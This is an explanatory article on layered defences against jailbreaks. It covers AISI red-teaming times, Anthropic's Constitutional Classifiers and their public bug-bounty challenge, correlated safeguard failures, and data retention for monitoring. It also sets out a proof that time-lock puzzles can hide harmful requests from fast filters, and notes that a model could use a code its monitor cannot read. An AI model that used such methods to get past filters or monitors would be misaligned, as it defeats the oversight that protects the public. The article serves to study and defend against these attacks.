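# Layered defences against jailbreaks in deployed AI models, and what monitoring and data retention cost

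## What jailbreaks are and how layered safeguards work

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and makes it do something its developer meant to prevent. Some companies and officials say "bypass", and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) treats the two words as synonyms. Anthropic is the US company that makes the Claude models, including Fable 5. Developers worry most about jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, where a capable model could help an attacker far more than existing tools do.

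Developers of the most capable models do not expect to stop every jailbreak, so they protect the model with several imperfect safeguards and monitor how people use it to shut out attackers who get through. Monitoring can require the company to store what customers write and what the model answers, but some customers have contracts that largely rule this out.

### How people reach a model, and where safeguards sit

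Most people use a model through the developer's own chat application. Businesses often use an application programming interface (API) instead, which lets their software send text to the model and receive its answers. They can also get access through a cloud reseller. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a help page about the company's most capable systems, lists Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry alongside Anthropic's own applications and API.

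On all these routes, the model stays on servers that the developer or reseller controls, and every prompt passes through them. Most safeguards depend on that. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can run a copy and remove the protections. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work there, Xander Davies reported much less progress against attackers who can alter the weights.

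Developers build some protection into the model itself by training it to refuse dangerous requests. This training applies however a request reaches the model. But the same network produces both the refusals and the answers, so a prompt that makes the model behave unusually can also stop it from refusing.

Safety classifiers are smaller automated systems that work alongside the model, scanning requests or answers during use and blocking those that look dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair that Anthropic trained on examples generated from written rules. One scans the request, partly to catch attempts to have the answer disguised so that it would look innocent by itself. The other scans the answer as it appears and can cut it off partway. Classifiers also block harmless requests by mistake, which engineers call false positives. Anthropic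 deliberately accepts some of these to lower the chance of missing a harmful request. It sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin".

In offline monitoring, the provider later analyses stored conversations, often across many requests or accounts. This cannot take back an answer that an attacker has already received, but it can expose a pattern that no single request shows. If the pattern points to misuse, the provider can use what it learned to repair the classifiers and can ban the account, though its owner may open another.

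Developers can also limit who gets access to a model. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer, for a small group of approved partners in defensive cybersecurity. Developers do this because much security work is dual use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. A professional tester and a criminal may both want to break into a network, and they may phrase the request identically, so a classifier that sees only the text has little basis for telling them apart. In a draft framework for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic says the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation.

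### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Suppose a bakery puts a chatbot on its website and trains it to keep the recipes secret. One customer discovers that a roundabout question about oven safety makes the chatbot reveal the baking temperature of the rye loaf, but nothing about the flour, the yeast or any other bread. This is a narrow, or non-universal, jailbreak, which unblocks one specific behaviour and little else. Another customer finds a universal jailbreak, in this case a paragraph that makes the chatbot answer in full about every recipe when pasted in front of any question.

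Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak more precisely, as a prompting approach that reliably gets past safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a specific domain and draws out highly detailed, specific harmful information. Because the definition is limited to a domain, a technique can be universal for chemical weapons but useless for cyberattacks. Davies contrasts a universal jailbreak, a "recipe" that someone can reuse to get accurate harmful information, with the one-off case in which a model says something toxic.

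A jailbreak's breadth matters because serious harm usually takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues set out three conditions a model would have to meet to give a non-expert significant help with a dangerous scientific process. It must be reliable, since a non-expert cannot check the answers. It must help with the vast majority of the separate questions that come up along the way. Its answers must also be correct and detailed, well beyond general knowledge.

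A jailbreak has to be very reliable to get someone through a long project. If a project has 20 steps that each depend on a correct answer, and success on one question doesn't affect success on the next, a technique that works on 99% of questions gets someone through all 20 steps about 82% of the time. At 90% per question the figure falls to about 12%, and at 50% to roughly one in a million. Real attackers can improve these odds by retrying a failed question or filling a gap from a textbook, and an expert can often recognise a wrong answer. The calculation best describes a novice who follows instructions without being able to judge them, which is the kind of person the biological and chemical safeguards chiefly aim to stop.

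It fits cyberattacks less well, because an attacker can run a piece of code to see whether it works, and one discovery may be enough to do great damage. Anthropic accounts for this in its draft framework, where a newly found critical flaw in widely deployed software can raise a jailbreak's severity rating even if the jailbreak technique is narrow or unreliable. The company calls a jailbreak "minor" if it reaches only into the safety margin, where the answers it unblocks are probably harmless.

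### Defence in depth

Combining several imperfect safeguards, so that an attacker must get past all of them, is a form of defence in depth, an idea from safety engineering. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes how the idea developed in the nuclear industry. Engineers began by placing several physical barriers between radioactive material and the outside world, then added ways to protect the barriers themselves. The scheme eventually grew to five levels, which range from careful design to prevent faults, through systems that detect faults, control accidents and manage severe ones, to emergency response outside the plant. The aim is to prevent accidents and, where prevention fails, to limit the consequences. Similarly, refusal training, classifiers and access limits are meant to prevent attacks on AI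 models from succeeding, while monitoring, bans and repairs limit what a successful attacker can do next.

The best-known illustration of layered defence is the "Swiss cheese" model of James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. *Patient safety in dentistry* dates the model to 1990, and Larouzee (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, says it developed over about ten years, with direct influence from the engineer John Wreathall. In Reason's *Human error* (2000), an article for doctors, each defensive layer is a slice of cheese with holes that open, close and move about. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through. Some holes come from mistakes made at the time. Others come from what Reason calls latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers or managers built in long before. In an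 AI product, a latent condition could be a classifier that nobody had connected to one of the cloud routes.

AI developers have adopted both the term and the picture. Sharma and colleagues cite Reason for their pairing of classifiers with a trained model, and the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring. The comparison with accidents is limited, however, because people write jailbreaks deliberately. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a study of how people understand the metaphor, notes that the model emphasises randomness rather than deliberate action. People who write jailbreaks can try thousands of prompts, keep whatever gets past one layer, and adjust it until it gets past the next.

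### What happens when layers fail together

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, meaning that getting past one layer doesn't change an attack's chance of getting past another, then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks get past all three. That is 10 out of 10,000. If all three layers miss the same attacks, 1,000 out of 10,000 succeed, and the second and third layers add no protection. Testing each layer separately would show the same 10% miss rate in both cases.

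Real systems fall somewhere between. For two layers that receive the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the joint miss rate as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates of the two layers and ρ is the correlation between their failures. With two layers at 10%, a correlation of zero gives 1%. A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%, and complete correlation gives 10%. Adding a layer still helps whenever it blocks anything that the other one lets through, though by much less than simple multiplication suggests.

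Layers fail together when they share a weakness. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), gives a hospital example in which three separate checks protect a patient from surgery on the wrong side of the body, but the rush of an emergency can make all three fail. In nuclear plants, a fire or flood can both cause an accident and disable the equipment for dealing with it, which is why the IAEA report calls the independence of the levels "a key element" of the scheme.

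Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often layered safeguards fail together when screening the actions of software agents, such as a command to delete a database. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions they should have blocked. If their failures had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. A set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% on its own, but combining it with one of the judges cut the miss rate to 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. Layers that work in different ways therefore seem to protect better than several of the same kind. But Yang didn't test attackers who adapt to the defences, and anyone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. Even without an attacker, the rules' miss rate rose to 52.9% on a set of cases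 outside their intended field.

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around two small open-weight models from 2023 and ran an automated attack adapted to each safeguard. The safeguards tended to fail on the same harmful requests. However, two runs of the same attack on a model with no safeguards also agreed closely on which requests succeeded, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards clearly exceeded that level. Much of the overlap may therefore arise because some requests are easier to extract from the model than others, with or without safeguards. A safeguard's strength also depended on the attack. A classifier cut one method's success rate from 74% to 3%, but a different method still succeeded 19% of the time with about a thirtieth of the search effort. Newer models with purpose-built classifiers may behave differently, but the experiment gives a good reason to test an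 assembled system as a whole, since multiplying the scores of its parts can overstate its protection.

False positives, by contrast, add up across layers because any single layer can block a request. Three layers that each block 1% of harmless requests will together block almost 3% if their mistakes are independent, but only 1% if they all block the same requests. Varied layers, which help against attackers, therefore also mean more refusals for ordinary users. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the full set of seven safeguards wrongly refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% predicted from separate measurements of each safeguard.

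### Monitoring, stored data and Anthropic's strategy

Offline monitoring differs from the other layers because it can draw on a whole series of exchanges. A classifier that scans one exchange at a time may pass twenty innocent-looking questions, while an analyst who has the whole series can see where they lead. This analysis requires the exchanges to be stored, and Anthropic gives this as the reason its most capable models need safeguards that cover a stored window of use.

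That requirement conflicts with zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and answers after processing them. Law firms, hospitals and banks handle confidential material, and any copy on the provider's servers could leak or a court could demand it. Anthropic also makes ZDR a condition of the contract that US health-privacy rules call for when customers use Claude with health records in some ways.

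Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers under zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, and it may store prompts and answers where the law requires it or to combat misuse. Customers need the company's approval for a ZDR agreement, which can also cover Anthropic models used through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

Anthropic combined these elements in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on 12 June 2026 after a reported jailbreak led the government to restrict the model. The company wrote that perfect resistance did not appear possible, so it aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or, if universal, very hard to produce, and to use thorough monitoring to detect successful attacks and stop them quickly. To support this monitoring, it required 30-day retention of customers' data with Fable 5, which it said had real drawbacks in its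 dealings with customers.

The effort needed to find a universal jailbreak varies a good deal between products. Anthropic reported that thousands of hours of red-teaming, authorised attempts to break a system's safeguards to find weaknesses, had found none in Fable 5 by the date of the statement. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* cites research by one of its authors that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

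## The UK AI Security Institute's tests, and why perfect resistance is thought out of reach

By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had spent two years attacking the safeguards of leading AI models, usually in partnership with the companies that make them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, released with a factsheet dated 18 December 2025, AISI reported finding a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The results bear on whether anyone can build a model that resists every jailbreak, because AISI attacked models from several companies and had no product of its own to defend.

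### How the institute tests safeguards

AISI's testers pose as attackers and try to get the model to give answers that break the company's policies. They look especially for universal jailbreaks. They also check the quality of the answers, since a prompt that gets past the safeguards is of little use if it makes the model less competent. The universal jailbreaks they had found by December 2025 produced forbidden information almost as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards.

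When an attack works, the testers report it and help the company fix the weakness. Davies, whose team does this work, cited OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers as examples from 2025.

Companies sometimes tell the testers more than an outside attacker could learn. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of three models, states that AISI received the exact wording of the policies, the reasoning of the automated safety monitor, and immediate feedback on how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. This information helps testers find weaknesses before criminals do. Without it, an outsider of equal skill would probably have needed longer than AISI did.

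The institute measures the strength of safeguards mainly by how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. Davies called this a "pretty rough metric". The time depends on who is attacking and what they already know, and AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its own specialists.

### Attack times in 2025

In his talk of 1 December 2025, Davies gave three comparisons of how long his team had needed.

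| What differed | Quicker attack | Slower attack |
|---|---|---|
| Release date (two systems, six months apart) | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Type of request (other harmful content, then biological misuse, on one model) | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Provider (recent models from different companies) | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

The first comparison covers two leading systems from 2024 and 2025, which the team attacked with requests about biological misuse. The testers used a publicly known weakness against the earlier system, so the 10 minutes do not include the work of discovering it. They had to invent a new attack for the later system, and AISI puts the increase in effort at about 40 times. AISI did not name the systems, so the figures do not establish that any single product improved by that much. The figures also measure how readily a model complied, which AISI cautions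 is an imperfect guide to danger because the answers may be inaccurate or a novice may be unable to use them.

AISI links this progress to the layers several companies had added, including better refusal training, classifiers that run during the conversation, and faster discovery and repair of universal jailbreaks. Companies had concentrated these efforts on biological misuse, which explains the gap in the second row. A monitoring model built to recognise questions about pathogens may do nothing about other dangerous subjects. Biological weapons may also be easier to guard against because a company can block more of the subject without obstructing legitimate users. Even within one category, AISI found that a model answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

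More capable models showed only a weak tendency to resist attacks better in a public competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan AI, where people attacked models in many different situations. AISI used the data to check whether newer models, which are usually more capable, might resist better simply because they understand what an attacker is after. It compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The R² was 0.097 (a correlation of about 0.31), which means that differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the differences in resistance.

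The competition covered a wider range of misuse than the attack times in the table, and Davies described GPQA as a flawed measure of capability. All the models date from before 2026. But the result fits the differences between providers, whose recent models varied tenfold in the time they took to break. Davies attributed the large gains to targeted investment by companies.

### Results from 2026

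In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation makes the time experts need to find a jailbreak a less reliable measure of safety, because an attacker can replace some of that time with computing time.

OpenAI published the results of AISI's work on GPT-5.6 in July 2026. Over several rounds, AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI changed the system in response. In every round AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding a software flaw and writing code to exploit it, and did not appear to reduce its performance on public tests of offensive hacking. OpenAI worked to block every jailbreak AISI had reported by launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

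Fable 5 may be an exception to the record that AISI described in December 2025. Anthropic said on 12 June 2026 that red-teaming by AISI and other groups had found no universal jailbreak for the model, and on 30 June it wrote that this was still true.

The results for GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 are hard to compare, partly because the companies define a universal jailbreak differently. OpenAI counts any technique that works on many different prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. Anthropic defines it as a method that "can very broadly bypass the model's safeguards" and unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. A moderately broad technique could therefore meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. Anthropic also gave only a combined total of testing hours for all the groups involved, and it published the first of its two statements while contesting a government order against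 the model. In that statement, it predicted that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

### Why developers expect some jailbreaks to remain

OpenAI also expects this, writing that some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model. One reason is the number of possible messages. A classifier learns the boundary between harmful and harmless requests from a limited set of examples, but must apply it to every request it receives. A 100-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10⁴⁰⁰ possible forms. Most are nonsense, but a model may react to nonsense too, and people can also write in other languages or make up codes.

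Developers can test only a tiny sample of these inputs. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search GPT-5.6 for universal jailbreaks. In a separate, deliberately difficult evaluation, its monitoring system missed about 5% of high-risk biology cases and 19% of high-risk cybersecurity cases.

No one has written an exact rule for harmfulness that covers every request, so classifiers have to estimate it from examples and can make mistakes. An unlimited number of inputs does not by itself make mistakes inevitable. A computer program can add any two whole numbers correctly, given enough memory, by following an exact rule. The claim that perfect resistance is out of reach concerns models that still answer ordinary questions, since a model that refused everything would avoid every jailbreak but nobody would use it.

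Davies said that his team had responded to each advance by defenders with more sophisticated attacks, and that a solution was still a long way off. OpenAI's work on GPT-5.6 shows that repairs can stop a known attack. The company took the best universal jailbreak from its automated search and applied it to a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the attack at first succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and after repairs on none. But this result covers only one attack, and AISI's testers found others in every round of their own work.

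Dual use creates a different difficulty. Suppose 1,000 people send a model an identical request to find flaws in a piece of software, and 990 of them maintain the software while 10 want to attack it. A classifier that sees only the text has to treat all 1,000 alike, so it either blocks 990 legitimate users or lets 10 attackers through. More training cannot solve this, because nothing in the text shows which group a user belongs to.

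Anthropic trains Fable 5's classifiers to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly harmless. By widening or narrowing the safety margin, the company can choose which kind of mistake to make more often. Checking who users are adds information that the text of a request lacks, and both OpenAI and Anthropic give vetted users wider access. An attacker can still take over a trusted account, a risk OpenAI plans for with GPT-6 Astra, a later and more capable model.

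Strictly speaking, an attacker who asks for something the policy allows has not jailbroken the model. Dual use is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that developers can prevent all misuse than to doubt that a model could resist every jailbreak.

The same qualification applies when people divide a harmful project into harmless parts. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI warns that someone can spread a harmful project over several accounts, products and conversations while each step stays within the rules. Attackers split their work this way in real campaigns that used Claude. Offline monitoring may reveal the pattern, but not the parts that the attacker sends to another company's model or does by hand.

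### A theorem on the limits of filtering

Cryptographers have tried to prove some of these limits. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that sit outside a model and block dangerous prompts or answers. Its main theorem concerns a prompt filter that its developer can train by trying prompts on the model and looking at the answers. Once deployed, the filter lacks full access to the model's internal workings, needs much less computing time than the model, and must let ordinary prompts through.

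The theorem starts from any source of innocent prompts, provided that the prompts are varied enough. It states that there is then a model, and a second source that produces prompts about as quickly, with two properties:

- prompts from the second source can make the model produce harmful answers;
- no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles. These are locked messages that a sender can create quickly, but that anyone else needs a set amount of computing time to open, even with many computers working in parallel. The version that Ball and colleagues use relies on the function

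f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n,

where n is the product of two secret prime numbers p and q, r is a random number, t sets the difficulty, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Someone who knows only n has to start with r and square it t times in a row. The sender knows p and q, and can first replace the huge exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

In a toy example, p = 7 and q = 11, so n = 77, with r = 2 and t = 10. The slow route takes ten squarings. The sender instead divides 2¹⁰, or 1,024, by 6 × 10 = 60 and keeps the remainder, 4. The answer is 2⁴ = 16, which the ten squarings also give. In a real puzzle, the primes are too large for anyone to work out from n, and t is large enough that the slow route takes a long time.

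In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request with the solution to such a puzzle. The result looks like a string of random digits. A language model writes text by making random choices between possible next words, and the attacker uses the string in place of those choices to produce a prompt that reads like an innocent one. The model in the proof can recover the string from the wording, solve the puzzle, unlock the request and obey it. The filter does not have enough time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it cannot detect that the prompt contains a puzzle.

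Ball and colleagues extend the result to much more powerful filters, which also fail if the model shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a key the attacker can use. The proof for these cases needs weaker assumptions. They also show that filters that rewrite prompts can fail, under assumptions about watermarks that survive editing.

A further theorem concerns filters that screen the model's answers, including filters that run for longer than the model. It applies when neither the filter nor the model can directly check whether an answer will cause harm. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore matters less for blocking plain instructions for a known weapon than for judging the distant consequences of a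 complicated plan.

The main theorem proves that a model with this weakness exists, not that every model has jailbreaks. The proof builds such a model specifically to decode hidden requests and obey them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived, but reply that artificial-looking weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show how common such weaknesses are in the models people use.

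A more ordinary version of the problem does concern real products. AISI points out that if the model is more capable than the system monitoring it, an attacker might communicate with the model in a language or code that the monitor does not understand. In this way, greater capability could make a system easier to attack.

The theorem also does not cover safeguards that use the model's internal activity, such as the classifiers OpenAI added to two of its GPT-5.6 models, which check for patterns inside the model as it writes. Nor does it cover offline monitoring, which can take as long as it needs and so could in principle solve a puzzle that defeated a fast filter, though only after the model had answered. And the theorem does not rule out a model that unlocks the hidden request, recognises it as harmful and refuses. Ball and colleagues recommend something close to this, concluding that judgment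 has to be part of the model because filters outside it cannot guarantee safety.

### How much harder attacks have become

The best evidence against pessimism is that some attacks now take much more effort. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one system and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, which would be a much larger change if other testers confirm the result. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the GPT-5.6 models. The share of requests that got past the model's refusals, before any classifier could block them, therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%.

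Making attacks harder can protect people even if jailbreaks remain. OpenAI says a serious cyberattack using a model takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. If the attacker needs a new jailbreak for each exchange, the attack takes much more effort and the model performs worse. OpenAI therefore prioritises blocking universal jailbreaks over those that work on a single task.

But seven hours is about one working day for a specialist, and a criminal group or a government could easily put in that much work. Only the person who finds a universal jailbreak has to do that work, because others can copy the technique until the company notices and blocks it. The protection therefore depends on how quickly the company detects and fixes jailbreaks, as well as on how hard the first one is to find.

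Strong safeguards on the leading models may also protect the public for only a limited time. AISI explains that the cost of building a model with a given capability has fallen quickly. Other developers will eventually be able to produce similar models, and some may release them with weak safeguards or publish their weights. The delay, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", still gives society a chance to prepare, for instance by using the same capability to find and repair software flaws.

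### Not yet, not with present methods, or never

There is strong evidence that no company has yet built a general-use model that resists every jailbreak. AISI broke every system it had tested by December 2025. Fable 5 may be an exception, but only for universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow ones.

There is also good, though less conclusive, evidence that present methods cannot achieve perfect resistance. Different companies have combined refusal training, classifiers and monitoring in different ways, and testers have kept finding ways past them. The companies benefit from this conclusion because it makes their own failures look unavoidable, but AISI does not, and its results also support it. Still, the conclusion rests on past experience, and defences have improved faster than some specialists expected. Davies said that six months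 earlier he would have been very happy to hear that a model would take his team seven hours to jailbreak.

The claim that perfect resistance is impossible in principle has much less support. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic suspected that perfect resistance was "not currently possible", and on 30 June it went further, calling it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust. No proof covers every useful model, and the work of Ball and colleagues does not provide one.

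Developers could also avoid part of the problem by keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model. AISI describes early evidence that removing certain harmful material from the training data can prevent a model from learning dangerous skills without losing harmless ones, though it is unclear how precisely this works in practice. A jailbreak cannot extract knowledge the model never learned, although a very capable model might work some of it out. The approach looks less promising for cybersecurity, where defenders need many of the same skills as attackers.

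Whether perfect resistance is impossible or only beyond present methods also matters to governments. In the dispute over Fable 5, the White House demanded a model without jailbreaks, which no developer has shown it can deliver. If a government made this a condition of release, companies would have to withhold their models or restrict them severely until someone found a better method, and nobody knows how long that would take.

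## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: making universal jailbreaks expensive

Constitutional Classifiers are the safety classifiers that guard Anthropic's more capable models. They are meant to make a universal jailbreak for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons so laborious to find that few attackers will succeed. Anthropic published the first version in early 2025 and a redesigned, cheaper one in January 2026. Outsiders have spent thousands of hours attacking the two versions, and their attempts provide unusually detailed evidence of how well classifiers work and how much they inconvenience ordinary users.

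### How the first version works

Training starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about which content to allow and which to block. The list for chemical weapons blocks topics such as acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, but allows topics such as household chemicals and school chemistry. It also excludes other crimes, such as making a fake identity document, from this classifier's task.

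Sharma and colleagues then used a version of Claude without refusal training to write the training examples, which were requests in every category followed by both harmful and harmless answers. They translated and paraphrased the examples and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers would learn to recognise a forbidden subject in unfamiliar wording. They also added ordinary requests and answers collected from contractors rather than from users' conversations. If a new danger appears, the company can rewrite the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real cases.

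Adding examples of the permitted categories made the classifiers over 40% more robust, probably because the classifiers learned to distinguish harmless from harmful chemistry more precisely.

The request classifier and the answer classifier are both language models adapted by training on these examples. After every token (a word or part of a word), the answer classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer there.

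During training, the answer classifier's score after t tokens is

p(t) = (1 − ω) × s(t) + ω × max(s(1), …, s(t)),

where s(t) is its estimate at that token and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. By the end, only the highest estimate so far counts. This matches how the classifier works in use, because the system cannot take back a decision to stop. If the estimates for three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.6, the answer ends at the second token, however innocent the third one looks. Training on the maximum from the beginning can be unstable, since each example then teaches the classifier only about its highest-scoring token.

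A classifier that checks an answer as it is generated may still stop it too late. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, cutting each blocked answer at the point where the classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases, or about 1.2%, the part the user would already have received was harmful.

### Choosing the threshold

The classifier's threshold sets the trade-off between missing harmful requests and blocking harmless ones. In an invented example with 100 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones, a threshold of 0.9 might catch 70 of the harmful requests and block 5 harmless ones, while a threshold of 0.5 might catch 95 and block 100. Reducing both kinds of mistake at once requires a better classifier.

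For the version meant for everyday use, Sharma and colleagues set limits on false positives, then searched for the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. They used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the rate of wrongly refused requests in longer conversations and wrongly block at most 5% of single requests.

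Where to set such limits depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a wrong refusal. Anthropic later chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that, soon after release, asking "What is protein?" was enough to get a user moved to a less capable model.

### Red-teaming the prototype

Anthropic first tested a prototype that prioritised blocking attacks over almost everything else. It recruited testers through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part over two months.

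The testers received ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that made the model answer all of them. An automated grader scored each answer against a list of key details, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as well as the answers of a model without safeguards.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five. Anthropic paid the testers $95,000, mostly for partial successes. It describes the effort as more than 3,000 hours, a cautious figure given its average estimate of 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The company calibrated these estimates with testers' self-reported hours and warns that they may be too high.

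The prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Its results therefore show that classifiers can resist determined testers if a company is willing to refuse that many requests from other users.

Many of the most successful testers also exploited the grading. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others drew out very long answers that happened to match items on the grader's list. The classifiers may therefore have leaked less useful information than the scores suggest. But testers spent some of their time exploiting the grading, so the total hours overstate how much effort went into attacking the classifiers.

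One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic does not count this as a classifier failure, but a real attacker would still have received the information.

Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much the prototype would reduce a novice's chance of completing a 50-step scientific process. They assumed that each step succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Based on their best tester's results, they assumed the novice would get a fully detailed answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed one otherwise. The estimated chance of completing the process was about 100,000 times lower than with an unguarded model. The calculation treats the steps as independent and ignores the novice's ability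 to go back and correct mistakes, so the real reduction could be much smaller.

### A version for everyday use

To make the classifiers practical, the team expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. It trained this version to block only chemical weapons content and tested it on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

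In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic says this increase was not statistically significant. The classifiers also increased the compute needed to generate answers by 23.7%.

People who work with chemicals would run into refusals far more often than the average user. In WildChat conversations about chemistry, the model refused 3.6% of requests and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers also blocked 1.5% of one set of harmless exam questions and 26% of a much harder set. Larger classifiers generally blocked fewer harmless questions at the same level of protection, which suggests that the small ones were too weak at chemistry to tell advanced science from weapons work.

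The 4.4% figure comes from a fixed set of attacks. Human attackers can study a refusal and try something else, so Anthropic next let the public attack a guarded model.

### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Sharma and colleagues put a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online. To win, participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. A jailbreak counted as universal only if the same strategy worked on all eight. Participants could see whether each answer had passed an automated grader.

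Anthropic counts as participants the 339 people who passed at least one question. They spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Including people who passed none, 13,960 users spent a combined total of more than 10,000 hours trying the system.

No participant got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four, a team of two people, had found a universal jailbreak. It called another's method borderline because it needed substantial changes for some questions and relied on the attacker supplying parts of the last answer. On the third day, the company had offered $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first person to pass every question by any means. It paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

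The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and fixed the weaknesses they found. But real attackers may have much longer than a week.

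Testers had found no universal jailbreak in the prototype with a similar amount of effort. The system used in the challenge refused fewer harmless requests, which may explain the difference, but the challenge also used different questions and attracted different people.

### The second generation

In the first design, one classifier checked only the request and the other checked only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a January 2026 paper led by Hoagy Cunningham and Jerry Wei, reports that attackers had learned to disguise or divide harmful content so that neither part looked harmful on its own. The team replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the request that produced it. In red-teaming, this more than halved the rate at which testers found serious flaws, but it used 50% more computing than the old pair.

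To save compute, the team added a less demanding classifier as a first stage. It screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to the more accurate classifier. A false alarm at this stage uses some extra computing time but does not cause a refusal, so the team could set the threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

In the final design, the first stage is a linear probe, which uses numbers from inside the guarded model. As Claude writes, its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The probe gives each activation a weight and adds up the results:

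z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b.

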